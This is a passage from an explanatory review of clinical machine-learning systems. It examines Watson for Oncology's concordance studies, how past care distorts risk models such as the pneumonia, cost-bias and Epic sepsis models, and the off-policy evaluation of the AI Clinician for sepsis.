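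Both reasons are sound. After an important trial, a doctor can change the answer to a constructed case immediately, without waiting for other physicians to change their orders. But relying on constructed cases makes the training set much smaller. According to internal IBM slides from July 2017 that STAT obtained, the number of training cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient allow 1,024 combinations, more than even the lung cancer set could cover. Jonathan Chen, who developed OrderRex, told STAT that he would want evidence that the invented patients were representative.

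Training may still have included some real cases. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a STAT investigation, describes a training session on bladder cancer after which the doctors planned to add cases from their own hospital. Whether a case was real or invented, its label was the treatment that Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors preferred, so the system did not learn from patients' outcomes.

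IBM's public statements obscured this. Two months before STAT published the slides, an IBM senior vice president said that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results".

### How the system ranked treatments

A clinician, or a nurse on the clinician's behalf, entered the patient's characteristics. The breast cancer module had 270 possible attributes, including tumour features, earlier treatments and other illnesses (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021, *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*). The system compared the patient's characteristics with what it had learned from the training cases, which served as its "ground truth", and sorted treatments into "recommended" (green), "for consideration" (orange or yellow) and "not recommended" (red).

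It then searched the literature for studies to show beside each option. The ranking of the options came from the training, and the studies did not always support it. Scientific American quotes Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon who sometimes received a recommendation for a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. The study shown in support covered patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, and the system could not explain the choice.

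The developers did not derive the ranking from the literature alone because a program that relies on statistics may miss a finding that changes a doctor's practice, while an expert can recognise it. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said in an interview quoted by Dark Daily that such a finding may not be the main point of a paper.

In the bladder cancer session, a surgeon, a radiation oncologist and a specialist in drug treatment met with five IBM engineers. They discussed whether the system should recommend removing the bladder when cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that in his experience the operation rarely cured such patients. The radiation oncologist was unsure whether an option should be marked green, as recommended, when no trial supported it. They still had to choose a colour. A green rating would look the same to a user in another country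 as one based on several large trials.

### The Manipal study

IBM and its customers tested the system mainly by measuring concordance, the share of cases in which its advice agreed with that of clinicians. In the best-known study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) compared the system with the tumour board at Manipal Hospital in Bangalore, India, a group of specialists who meet to agree on treatment. The board had made recommendations for 638 breast cancers between 2014 and 2016, and the system processed the same cases in 2016. Several of the study's authors worked for IBM.

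The study reports 93% concordance, but the result depends heavily on what counts as agreement. Enrico Coiera, who wrote a textbook on health informatics, criticized this figure in detail in a blog post. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, drew the two lower figures below from the study's own data.

| What counts as agreement | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The board's original choice was the system's "recommended" option | 46% |
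| The board's original choice was "recommended" or "for consideration" | 73% |
| The same, after the board had reconsidered the disagreements | 93% |

The first jump comes from including the second group of treatments. Coiera objects that the paper doesn't give the length of that list. A longer list is more likely to contain the board's choice.

The second jump comes from asking the board to reconsider the cases where it had disagreed with the system, without showing it the system's advice. This was reasonable because new drugs and guidelines had appeared after 2014. However, the board reconsidered only those cases, so the figure could rise but not fall. The study would not have detected any changes of mind about the other cases. About three quarters of the original disagreements disappeared on the second review, which suggests that the board's own opinion was changing.

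The study also left out several rarer types of breast cancer because the system had not been trained for them. Two senior oncology trainees read the charts and entered the data, and the study did not test whether they would have coded the same case the same way. Coiera points out that reading the charts may be the harder part of the task.

### Where drugs, insurance and guidelines differ

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, covers 26 studies of the system, with concordance ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement was generally lower for advanced disease, for older patients and in places with limited access to the recommended therapies.

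*Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients*, a study of lung cancer, gives unusually clear reasons for the disagreements. The system did not support 33 of the 182 cases. In the remaining 149, it agreed with the hospital 98 times, or 65.8%. In 34 of the 51 disagreements, the system recommended chemotherapy and radiation together, while the Chinese doctors gave one after the other because they thought their patients often could not tolerate both at once. Another seven arose because the hospital used drugs common in China instead of the ones the system proposed. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) later found 73.3% agreement for 165 patients with advanced lung cancer in Beijing.

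In South Korea, the national insurance did not cover the treatment that the system most often recommended for breast cancer. In Denmark, oncologists at Copenhagen's Rigshospitalet agreed with the system in about 33% of cases and dropped the project. The head of the hospital's cancer centre told STAT that the system put too much weight on American studies.

A concordance rate counts all these disagreements the same way, though they have little in common. The Korean one is about money, so the advice may have been medically right but still useless. The Danish one is about which studies to trust. The Chinese disagreement over timing is about what patients can tolerate, which a trial could test.

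### What agreement can show

Suppose that each case has exactly one right treatment. Where the system and the board agree, both are right or both are wrong, and where they disagree, at most one is right. If they agree in a share c of cases, and r is the share in which each is right, then

|r_system − r_board| ≤ 1 − c

If the system and the board agree in 93% of cases, their accuracy can differ by at most 7 percentage points. For example, if the board is right in 70% of cases, the system is right in 63% to 77%. Concordance therefore limits the difference in accuracy between them, but it doesn't show how accurate either one is. With 33% agreement, as in Copenhagen, the system could be right in every case and the oncologists in a third of cases, or the other way round.

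A high agreement rate is still useful to a hospital that has independent reasons to trust its board. Somashekhar told STAT that for every case his board discussed, there were five it had no time for, and a fast approximation of the board could help with those. Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, told Fierce Biotech that the Manipal study was not designed to prove either side right, although he thought the agreement validated the system as useful.

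An American study, *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, suggests that concordance may partly reflect where a doctor has worked. Three breast cancer experts chose treatments without seeing the system's advice. The one who had practised at Memorial Sloan Kettering five years earlier chose the "recommended" option in 84% of cases, against 75% for her colleagues. The difference could easily be chance (P = 0.1), but it is in the direction one would expect if the system had learned that hospital's preferences.

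IBM funded the most careful comparison, which came late. Suwanvecho and colleagues took 313 pairs of treatments from Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, each with the system's option and the treatment the hospital's clinicians had given. Where the two differed, a panel of the hospital's oncologists judged both without knowing which was the system's.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Identical treatments, not reviewed | 166 |
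| Both acceptable | 53 |
| Only the hospital's treatment unacceptable | 19 |
| Only the system's treatment unacceptable | 47 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |

The system's option was unacceptable in 75 pairs (24%) and the hospital's in 47 (15%). These figures are better evidence than a concordance rate because the panel could find fault with either side. But "acceptable" meant in line with the hospital's practices, which favours the hospital's clinicians. The panel also never saw the 166 identical pairs, so it could not count any errors that the system and the clinicians shared.

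None of these comparisons shows whether the system changed what doctors did. Suwanvecho and colleagues cite one study that examined this, in which a tumour board used the system for high-risk breast cancer. The board changed 5% of its decisions, and its guideline adherence rose from 89% to 97%. That is encouraging, though better adherence does not necessarily mean better survival.

### The disclosures of 2018

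The slides that STAT published in July 2018 came from two presentations that Norden had given inside IBM a year earlier. They reported that customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The hospital's advice sometimes departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, and the system was slow to adapt when guidelines changed. One presentation stated, more bluntly than IBM's marketing had, that the design of the concordance studies made negative findings unlikely.

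The example that drew most attention was a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The system recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug whose label warns against giving it to patients with serious bleeding because it can cause fatal haemorrhage. It is hard to believe that any specialist preferred this treatment. More likely, few or no training cases combined this cancer with severe bleeding, so the system applied an answer that was right for other patients. If so, the fault lay in how the developers turned the experts' knowledge into cases.

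IBM replied that it had improved the product through 11 software releases in the past year, including by adding national guidelines for several cancers. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that the bevacizumab recommendation was part of system testing and that no real patient had received it, and that the tool was meant to supplement a doctor's judgement. The documents mentioned no harm to patients. The hospital addressed the concern about injury, but not the complaint from doctors already using the product that much of its advice was unsuitable.

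### Whose judgement, and for which patients

Experts can use reasons that a record omits, which is the strongest argument for relying on them. In Bangkok, the panel accepted a drug combination that included bevacizumab for one patient with advanced lung cancer but rejected it for another, citing the risk of bleeding and the cost. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers in New York, defended his hospital's influence as "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that vast experience is the next best thing to randomised trials, especially for rare cancers.

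Experts can also update such a system deliberately, but this advantage was smaller in practice than in theory. Kris called updating "a struggle". He recalled that the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week of a conference presentation, and the team then had to add new literature and cases. A system that depends on constructed cases stays out of date until somebody rewrites them, while one trained on records follows changes in practice without that work, though late.

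The main objection is that the experts' experience comes from particular patients in a particular health system. Memorial Sloan Kettering's patients are generally affluent, and its doctors can prescribe drugs that hospitals elsewhere can't obtain or afford. Many users did not know how narrow the source was. At a Florida hospital, a senior doctor told patients that the system amounted to a "worldwide consultation".

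IBM allowed hospitals to adapt the system, but this created a different problem. Bumrungrad's oncologists follow Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, so the hospital could add them, but its doctors then saw little point in software that repeated what they had just entered. Norden's slides proposed a better arrangement. Standard guidelines, customised for each location, would supply the recommendations, and Memorial Sloan Kettering would mark where its own approach differed. A doctor in Seoul could then have seen which advice came from the guideline and which came from the New York hospital. STAT could not establish whether IBM ever did this.

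The system had the most to offer hospitals without cancer specialists. At one such hospital in Mongolia's capital, doctors followed its suggestions almost every time, according to the manager of the Watson programme at Bumrungrad, the company that owned most of the hospital. Generalists with little cancer training may well have done better by following the New York experts' preferences than their own. The near-perfect agreement could not confirm this, because the doctors were following the system's advice and the hospital had no tumour board to give a second opinion.

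## Risk models that absorb the effects of past care

Many learned systems recommend no treatment. They estimate how likely a patient is to die, develop a complication or need expensive care, and a clinician decides what to do about it. Such a model may seem to avoid the question of whose practice to follow, because whether a patient died is not a matter of opinion. However, clinicians were treating the patients in the records, and the treatment affected who died. With π_b again standing for the clinicians' past pattern of decisions, a model trained on deaths learns

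P(death | s) = Σ_a π_b(a | s) × P(death | s, a)

A risk model trained on past records estimates the death rate of patients in state s, averaged over each treatment a according to how often clinicians chose it. If clinicians start to treat such patients differently, this average changes, even if the patients are just as ill as before when they arrive. Anyone choosing a treatment needs to know the risk under each option, which the average does not show.

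### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared several ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for people who don't need a hospital, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a problem with one of these methods, a program that produced readable rules. The program learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

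Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 5% of patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care and 20% would die if they stayed at home. A model trained on the records correctly predicts a 5% risk. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, patients with asthma will go home, and about 200 of every 1,000 will die instead of 50. The prediction was accurate for patients who would receive intensive care, but the hospital is using it to decide who can go without that care.

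A test on held-back records would not reveal the problem, because the patients with asthma in those records also went to intensive care. A model that has learned the asthma pattern scores better on such a test than one that hasn't. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the same pneumonia model as good for a health insurer but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. That seems right, because an insurer wants to know what will happen under the usual care, which is what the model predicts.

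Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original project, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each characteristic a weight. The project still chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the researchers could see that weight and change it. They knew ways to correct the neural networks for asthma too, but worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to advise against admitting them to hospital.

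Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer type of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, 10.86% of whom had died. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that had gone unnoticed in the original project. The researchers suspect the same cause, since such patients may receive earlier and more aggressive care, but did not confirm it.

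### Health spending as a measure of need

The pneumonia project at least predicted death, the outcome it was meant to prevent. Developers often choose a label that is only a proxy for what matters, and past care can then distort the label itself. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial model that American health systems use to find patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and additional appointments. The model uses a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict how much a patient's care will cost the following year.

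The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital for 2013–2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. The score predicted cost almost equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost $35,541 per Black patient and $34,059 per White patient.

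As a measure of illness, the score was badly biased. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had less well-controlled blood pressure and diabetes than White patients with the same score. This was because the score predicted spending, and Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in dealings with doctors. A model that predicts spending accurately therefore gives a lower score to people who receive less care for the same illness.

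The most quoted result comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows the size of the disparity, but the simulated swap is not a fix that a health system can put into practice.

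A separate experiment gives a better idea of what a new label would achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained models in the same way on different labels and examined the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's predictions.

| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

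Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made predictions of cost less accurate. Whether that loss of accuracy matters depends on whether the programme is meant to save money or to treat illness, which can't be determined from data.

Doctors could override the score, but this helped little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Within each band of scores, picking patients at random would have made that share 18.3%, while picking those predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%. The comparison leaves out administrative factors that also affected enrolment, but it still gives reason not to rely on a clinician's review to correct a poor label.

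### The Epic Sepsis Model

A model's inputs can also carry past care into its predictions. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic, which makes medical record software, released a model that calculates a sepsis score throughout a patient's stay and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect an infection.

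*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the model could identify sepsis before clinicians did. The researchers used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

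| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of clinicians' suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model does no better than chance. According to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model seems to have responded to the tests and treatments that clinicians ordered. This is label leakage, as with the troponin orders that predict a heart attack. Ghassemi and colleagues give the starker example of a model that predicts death from all data up to the end, which will learn that death follows when staff turn off the ventilator.

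Not all of the drop is due to leakage, because predicting earlier is also harder. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 over the last two rows, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the decline thus appears even in a model without data on doctors' orders. The study comes from a single centre, but *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* is consistent with it, reporting a median warning time of zero minutes across 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023.

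Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. By August 2025, according to the company, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 0.80 to 0.90 when only scores from before the first sign of clinicians' suspicion were counted. The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and the 2024 criticism applies to it less strongly.

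It still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. Measured performance also depends on which scores are counted. Most studies use each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, whereas staff see every score as it appears. In a preprint on 31,951 hospital stays, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.86 by the usual method and 0.62 when every score is included.

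Both the inputs and the label also still reflect past care. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version's inputs include medication administration and procedures. Wong and colleagues' label requires organ dysfunction together with a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient with untreated sepsis therefore counts as not having had it, and an alert for that patient counts as a false positive.

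The reverse error is also possible. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for someone whose organs are failing for a reason other than sepsis, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the measured accuracy. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, but this is only partly reassuring because the hospitals already used alerts from the old version, so the earlier rate may have included the same error.

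### Predictions that make themselves true

When clinicians act on a prediction, they change the outcomes later used to check it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital reserves it for the patients predicted by a model to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but these tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help.

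To see why the hospital might not notice, suppose it has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. Until now, all of them received radiotherapy, and the model has learned their survival rates correctly. Under the new rule, the hospital treats only patients whose predicted six-month survival is above 50%.

| Tumour | Predicted survival | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Alive at six months, new rule |
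|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The rule causes 20 additional deaths, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more than before. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the model was working better.

Checking calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 40% survival and only 20% of patients survived. The usual response is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model correctly predicts 20%, which gives the hospital even more reason to withhold treatment. The same would happen if the first model had wrongly predicted 20% from the start. Withholding radiotherapy would have lowered survival to the predicted 20%, and no later patient with a fast-growing tumour would have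 received the treatment that could have revealed the error.

A beneficial model can look as if it is failing. Suppose a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack, none of whom had received a preventive drug, and doctors start prescribing one that works. The high-risk group then has fewer heart attacks and becomes harder to tell apart from everyone else, so the AUROC falls. A hospital would be wrong to withdraw the model for this reason. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after clinicians start using it to choose treatments, it was useless for those choices, because the outcomes did not change.

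The proofs cover a simple setting, in which the model adds one yes-or-no characteristic and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. In that setting, the change in AUROC shows whether the model did harm. Most hospitals treated some patients and not others, so they can't use the change in AUROC this way. In any setting, though, accuracy after deployment measures whether the predictions came true, and patients may be better off when they don't.

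### Repairs and their limits

Obermeyer and colleagues show that changing a model's label can remove much of its bias without making it much harder to build. But the new label can also depend on past care. For example, a count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, so it probably still understates the needs of people who rarely see a doctor. The count also doesn't measure who would benefit from the programme. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most, which is plausible for someone with uncontrolled diabetes but less so for someone whose illness no longer responds to care.

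Developers can address the treatment problem more directly by predicting the outcome under a specific treatment. For pneumonia, the useful prediction is the risk of death if the patient stays at home, which is 20% for patients with asthma in the invented example. For the radiotherapy patients, a model would predict survival with and without treatment for each tumour type, so the hospital could see which patients the treatment helps. Predicted survival for fast-growing tumours would be 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without it. If radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, both predictions for them would be 60%.

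Such predictions require records of similar patients who received each treatment. Ghassemi and colleagues suggest that asthma may raise the predicted risk of death in a model that also accounts for the level of care. But if hospitals sent nearly every patient with asthma to intensive care, there are few records of such patients being treated at home. Those few probably had mild cases, so the comparison would again suffer from confounding by indication. A randomised trial would avoid this, but it would mean sending some patients with asthma home, and Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to collect better data.

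Restricting the inputs to what the record contained before clinicians acted is a sensible remedy for the leakage in the sepsis model. It also tests the model fairly, even if the result is disappointing, as with the AUROC of 0.51 for the comparison model without orders. The restriction is hard to apply thoroughly because the absence of a test also reflects a clinician's judgement. In the pneumonia data, patients without a measurement of blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk, presumably because doctors skipped the test when a patient looked well. Ghassemi and colleagues warn that a model that relies on missing tests can go wrong when it moves to a hospital that orders those tests more routinely.

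This remedy would not have prevented the distortion involving asthma. A history of asthma is recorded long before the patient catches pneumonia, so any rule about timing would allow it as an input. The treatment clinicians gave afterwards caused the distortion by affecting the outcome, not the inputs.

Editing a model by hand can correct such a pattern if the model is readable. The one that Caruana and colleagues used adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic and from some pairs of them:

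log odds of death = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here β₀ is a baseline, f_j is the contribution of characteristic j, and f_ij is the contribution of the pair i and j. A clinician can view each f_j as a graph. An editor can set the asthma term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the rest of the model. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly above that of the less readable methods in the comparison, so readability did not reduce accuracy here.

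However, somebody has to recognise that a term is wrong. Asthma stood out because doctors know that it makes pneumonia more dangerous. Other patterns are more ambiguous. For example, the same model shows a jump in risk at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently or whether the jump is an artefact. An expert can read the pneumonia model's 56 terms in an afternoon, but the team's model for hospital readmission has more than 4,000. Deleting a characteristic such as asthma and retraining the model may not fix the problem, because related characteristics, such as wheezing, can take over part of its effect.

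The editor must also choose a new value for the asthma term. Setting it to zero gives a patient with asthma the same predicted risk as an otherwise similar patient without it, which is still too low for someone who may be sent home. A positive value would be safer, but the records contain too few untreated patients to estimate how large it should be, so the editor has to rely on a clinician's judgement or on evidence from outside the data.

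## The AI Clinician: survival as the standard in sepsis

The AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London, estimates what would follow from each of several treatments and recommends the one with the best expected survival. A model that predicts what will happen under the usual care can't show whether different care would be better. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained the system on the records of intensive care patients with sepsis (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). It learned from doctors' decisions without treating them as correct. By its standard, advice that most doctors would not have given is best practice if more patients survive.

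The system advises on intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors have traditionally set a target blood pressure, given fluid until it brought no further improvement, and added a vasopressor if the pressure was still too low. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still disputed, and more than 40% of patients die in hospital once they reach septic shock, the stage at which fluids alone can't maintain blood pressure. Because practice varies so much, imitating the average doctor would be hard to defend, which makes sepsis a good case for judging treatment by outcomes.

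### From records to a treatment policy

The developers used 17,083 admissions to the intensive care units of a Boston teaching hospital. For each one, they took up to 72 hours of data from around the onset of sepsis and divided them into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering program grouped steps with similar measurements into 750 states. Death and discharge were two further states, which ended a patient's sequence.

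Each action combines a fluid dose with a vasopressor dose. The developers divided fluid into five levels, from none to more than 530 ml in four hours, and vasopressors into another five, giving 25 combinations. They counted how often patients in state s who received combination a were in state s′ at the next step, and turned the counts into probabilities, T(s′ | s, a). They ignored transitions seen fewer than five times, so that the system could choose only among treatments that doctors had used with some frequency.

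The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not, with nothing in between. The value of an action is the reward that patients can expect if they receive it now and the best available treatment afterwards:

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × max_a′ Q(s′, a′)]

R(s′), the reward for reaching the next state, is zero until the end. The discount factor γ was 0.99, so a reward one step later counts for 1% less. In an invented example, 70% of patients who receive a low vasopressor dose and little fluid move to a state worth 80 points, and 30% move to one worth −20. The value of this treatment is 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 20) = 49.5. If a large amount of fluid without a vasopressor leads to the same two states in 60% and 40% of patients, its value is 39.6, so the system recommends the first treatment.

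To find the value of every state, the program starts with a random policy and calculates what each state is worth under it. It then changes the policy to take the best action in each state, recalculates the values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. This lets it combine good decisions by different doctors into a sequence of treatments that no single patient received.

The developers tested the policy on 79,073 admissions from a second American database, which covered 128 hospitals. It recommended less fluid than doctors had given and more vasopressor, which patients would have received 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones and rose as the gap widened in either direction.

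### Estimating the results of a policy that nobody followed

No doctor had used the AI Clinician to treat these patients. The developers therefore needed off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a new decision rule would do from data produced by a different one. They used importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have recommended. Patient i receives the weight

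w_i = Π_t π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)

The product runs over all the patient's time steps, and π_b is again the behaviour policy, the doctors' pattern of decisions. The estimated value of the new policy is the weighted average of the patients' rewards, Σ w_i G_i / Σ w_i, where G_i is patient i's discounted reward.

Suppose that 1,000 patients each face two decisions, that the new policy always recommends a vasopressor, and that doctors gave one 10% of the time. About ten patients will have received a vasopressor both times. Each of them has a weight of 1/0.1 × 1/0.1 = 100, and the other 990 have a weight of zero, so estimated mortality under the new policy depends only on those ten. If one of them died, the estimate is 10%, and if two died, it is 20%.

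Real stays involve more decisions, averaging about 14 steps in the Boston data, and a patient's treatment has to match the policy at every step to keep a large weight. The table shows how many patients would match throughout if every stay had 14 steps and agreement were independent from one step to the next.

| Doctors' agreement with the policy at each step | Patients who match at all 14 steps | Of 3,417 Boston patients held back for testing | Of 79,073 patients in the second database |
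|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23% | 782 | 18,089 |
| 70% | 0.7% | 23 | 536 |
| 50% | 0.006% | 0.2 | 5 |

In the second database, actual vasopressor doses were close to the recommended dose 58% of the time and fluid doses 36% of the time, so both were close at most 36% of the time. The true overlap between actual treatment and the policy is larger than this suggests, because the 25 dose categories are broader than the margins used for those percentages and because agreement tends to last for a whole stay. For example, a patient who needs neither treatment may match the policy throughout. The patients with the most weight in the estimate are therefore unlikely to be typical.

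The developers assumed that the policy follows its own recommendation only 99% of the time, so a single mismatch makes a patient's weight very small rather than zero. Conversely, if doctors chose the recommended action in only 5% of cases, a patient who received it gets a factor of 0.99/0.05, or about 20, for that step. Two such steps multiply the weight by almost 400.

On a scale from −100 to +100, the doctors' policy had an estimated value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's policy had 84.5, which is suspiciously high. Without discounting, 84.5 would mean a mortality of about 8%, half the 16.4% in-hospital mortality in that database. With discounting, a patient who survives after 14 steps contributes only about 87 points, so an average of 84.5 would mean that nearly everyone lived. Better doses of fluid and vasopressor are very unlikely to achieve that, so a flaw in the estimate is the more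 plausible explanation.

The developers had built 500 versions of the model and chosen the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound. Choosing this way favours versions that scored well by chance. Testing on the second database partly guards against this, but not against an error common to both databases, such as one that arises because doctors everywhere treat sicker patients differently.

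### Reasons that the records leave out

Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician in 2019, and Komorowski, Celi and colleagues answered it point by point in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). One of Jeter and colleagues' objections was that a policy of giving no drugs also outperformed the doctors in most runs of their own model. Komorowski and colleagues replied that importance weighting evaluates such a policy only on patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest patients. They added that the AI Clinician can't have the same bias, because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do.

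This reply explains the odd result but also confirms that the method can prefer a policy because of the patients who received it. The AI Clinician's estimate could still be wrong because its policy may favour a different group of patients. Doctors who choose a dose also know things that the 48 variables omit. The 2026 *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* from the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) tell them to identify unstable shock by physical examination, from signs such as mottled skin or an ashen appearance. If a doctor raises the dose for a patient with mottled skin and the patient dies, the model's data include the high dose and the death but not the sign that prompted the dose. This problem, called confounding by indication, recurs at every step of the stay.

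The same problem affects the finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations. A patient can receive a litre more fluid than recommended only if doctors were giving a lot of fluid, which they do mostly for people who are deteriorating. Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison averaged the dose gap over each patient's stay, so someone who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

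One exchange concerned a patient whose mean arterial pressure (the average pressure over a heartbeat) stayed near 50 mmHg for more than ten hours while doctors barely raised the vasopressor dose. Komorowski and colleagues called this a very unusual decision and suspected "external factors". They are probably right, but that explanation supports the critics' case, because a learned system has no access to those factors either. The developers had met the same problem when they excluded patients whose doctors had stopped trying to save them, because they had to infer that decision from stopped vasopressors and death soon afterwards.

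Jeter and colleagues also argued that nearly two thirds of the patients didn't need the system because they never received a vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues rightly objected that this treats human doctors as the gold standard. If survival is the standard, a doctor's decision to withhold a drug can't show that the patient didn't need it. But this argument also removes an easy check on the system, because unusual advice might be a discovery or an error, and only a reliable estimate of survival could distinguish them.

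### Rare choices, coarse steps and a late reward

Komorowski and colleagues restricted the system to treatments that doctors had used. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended combination, a figure they present as reassuring in their reply. In the other 237 states, almost a third, at most 5% of patients had received it. The estimates for those recommendations rest on the fewest cases, and the doctors who made such unusual choices probably had unusual patients.

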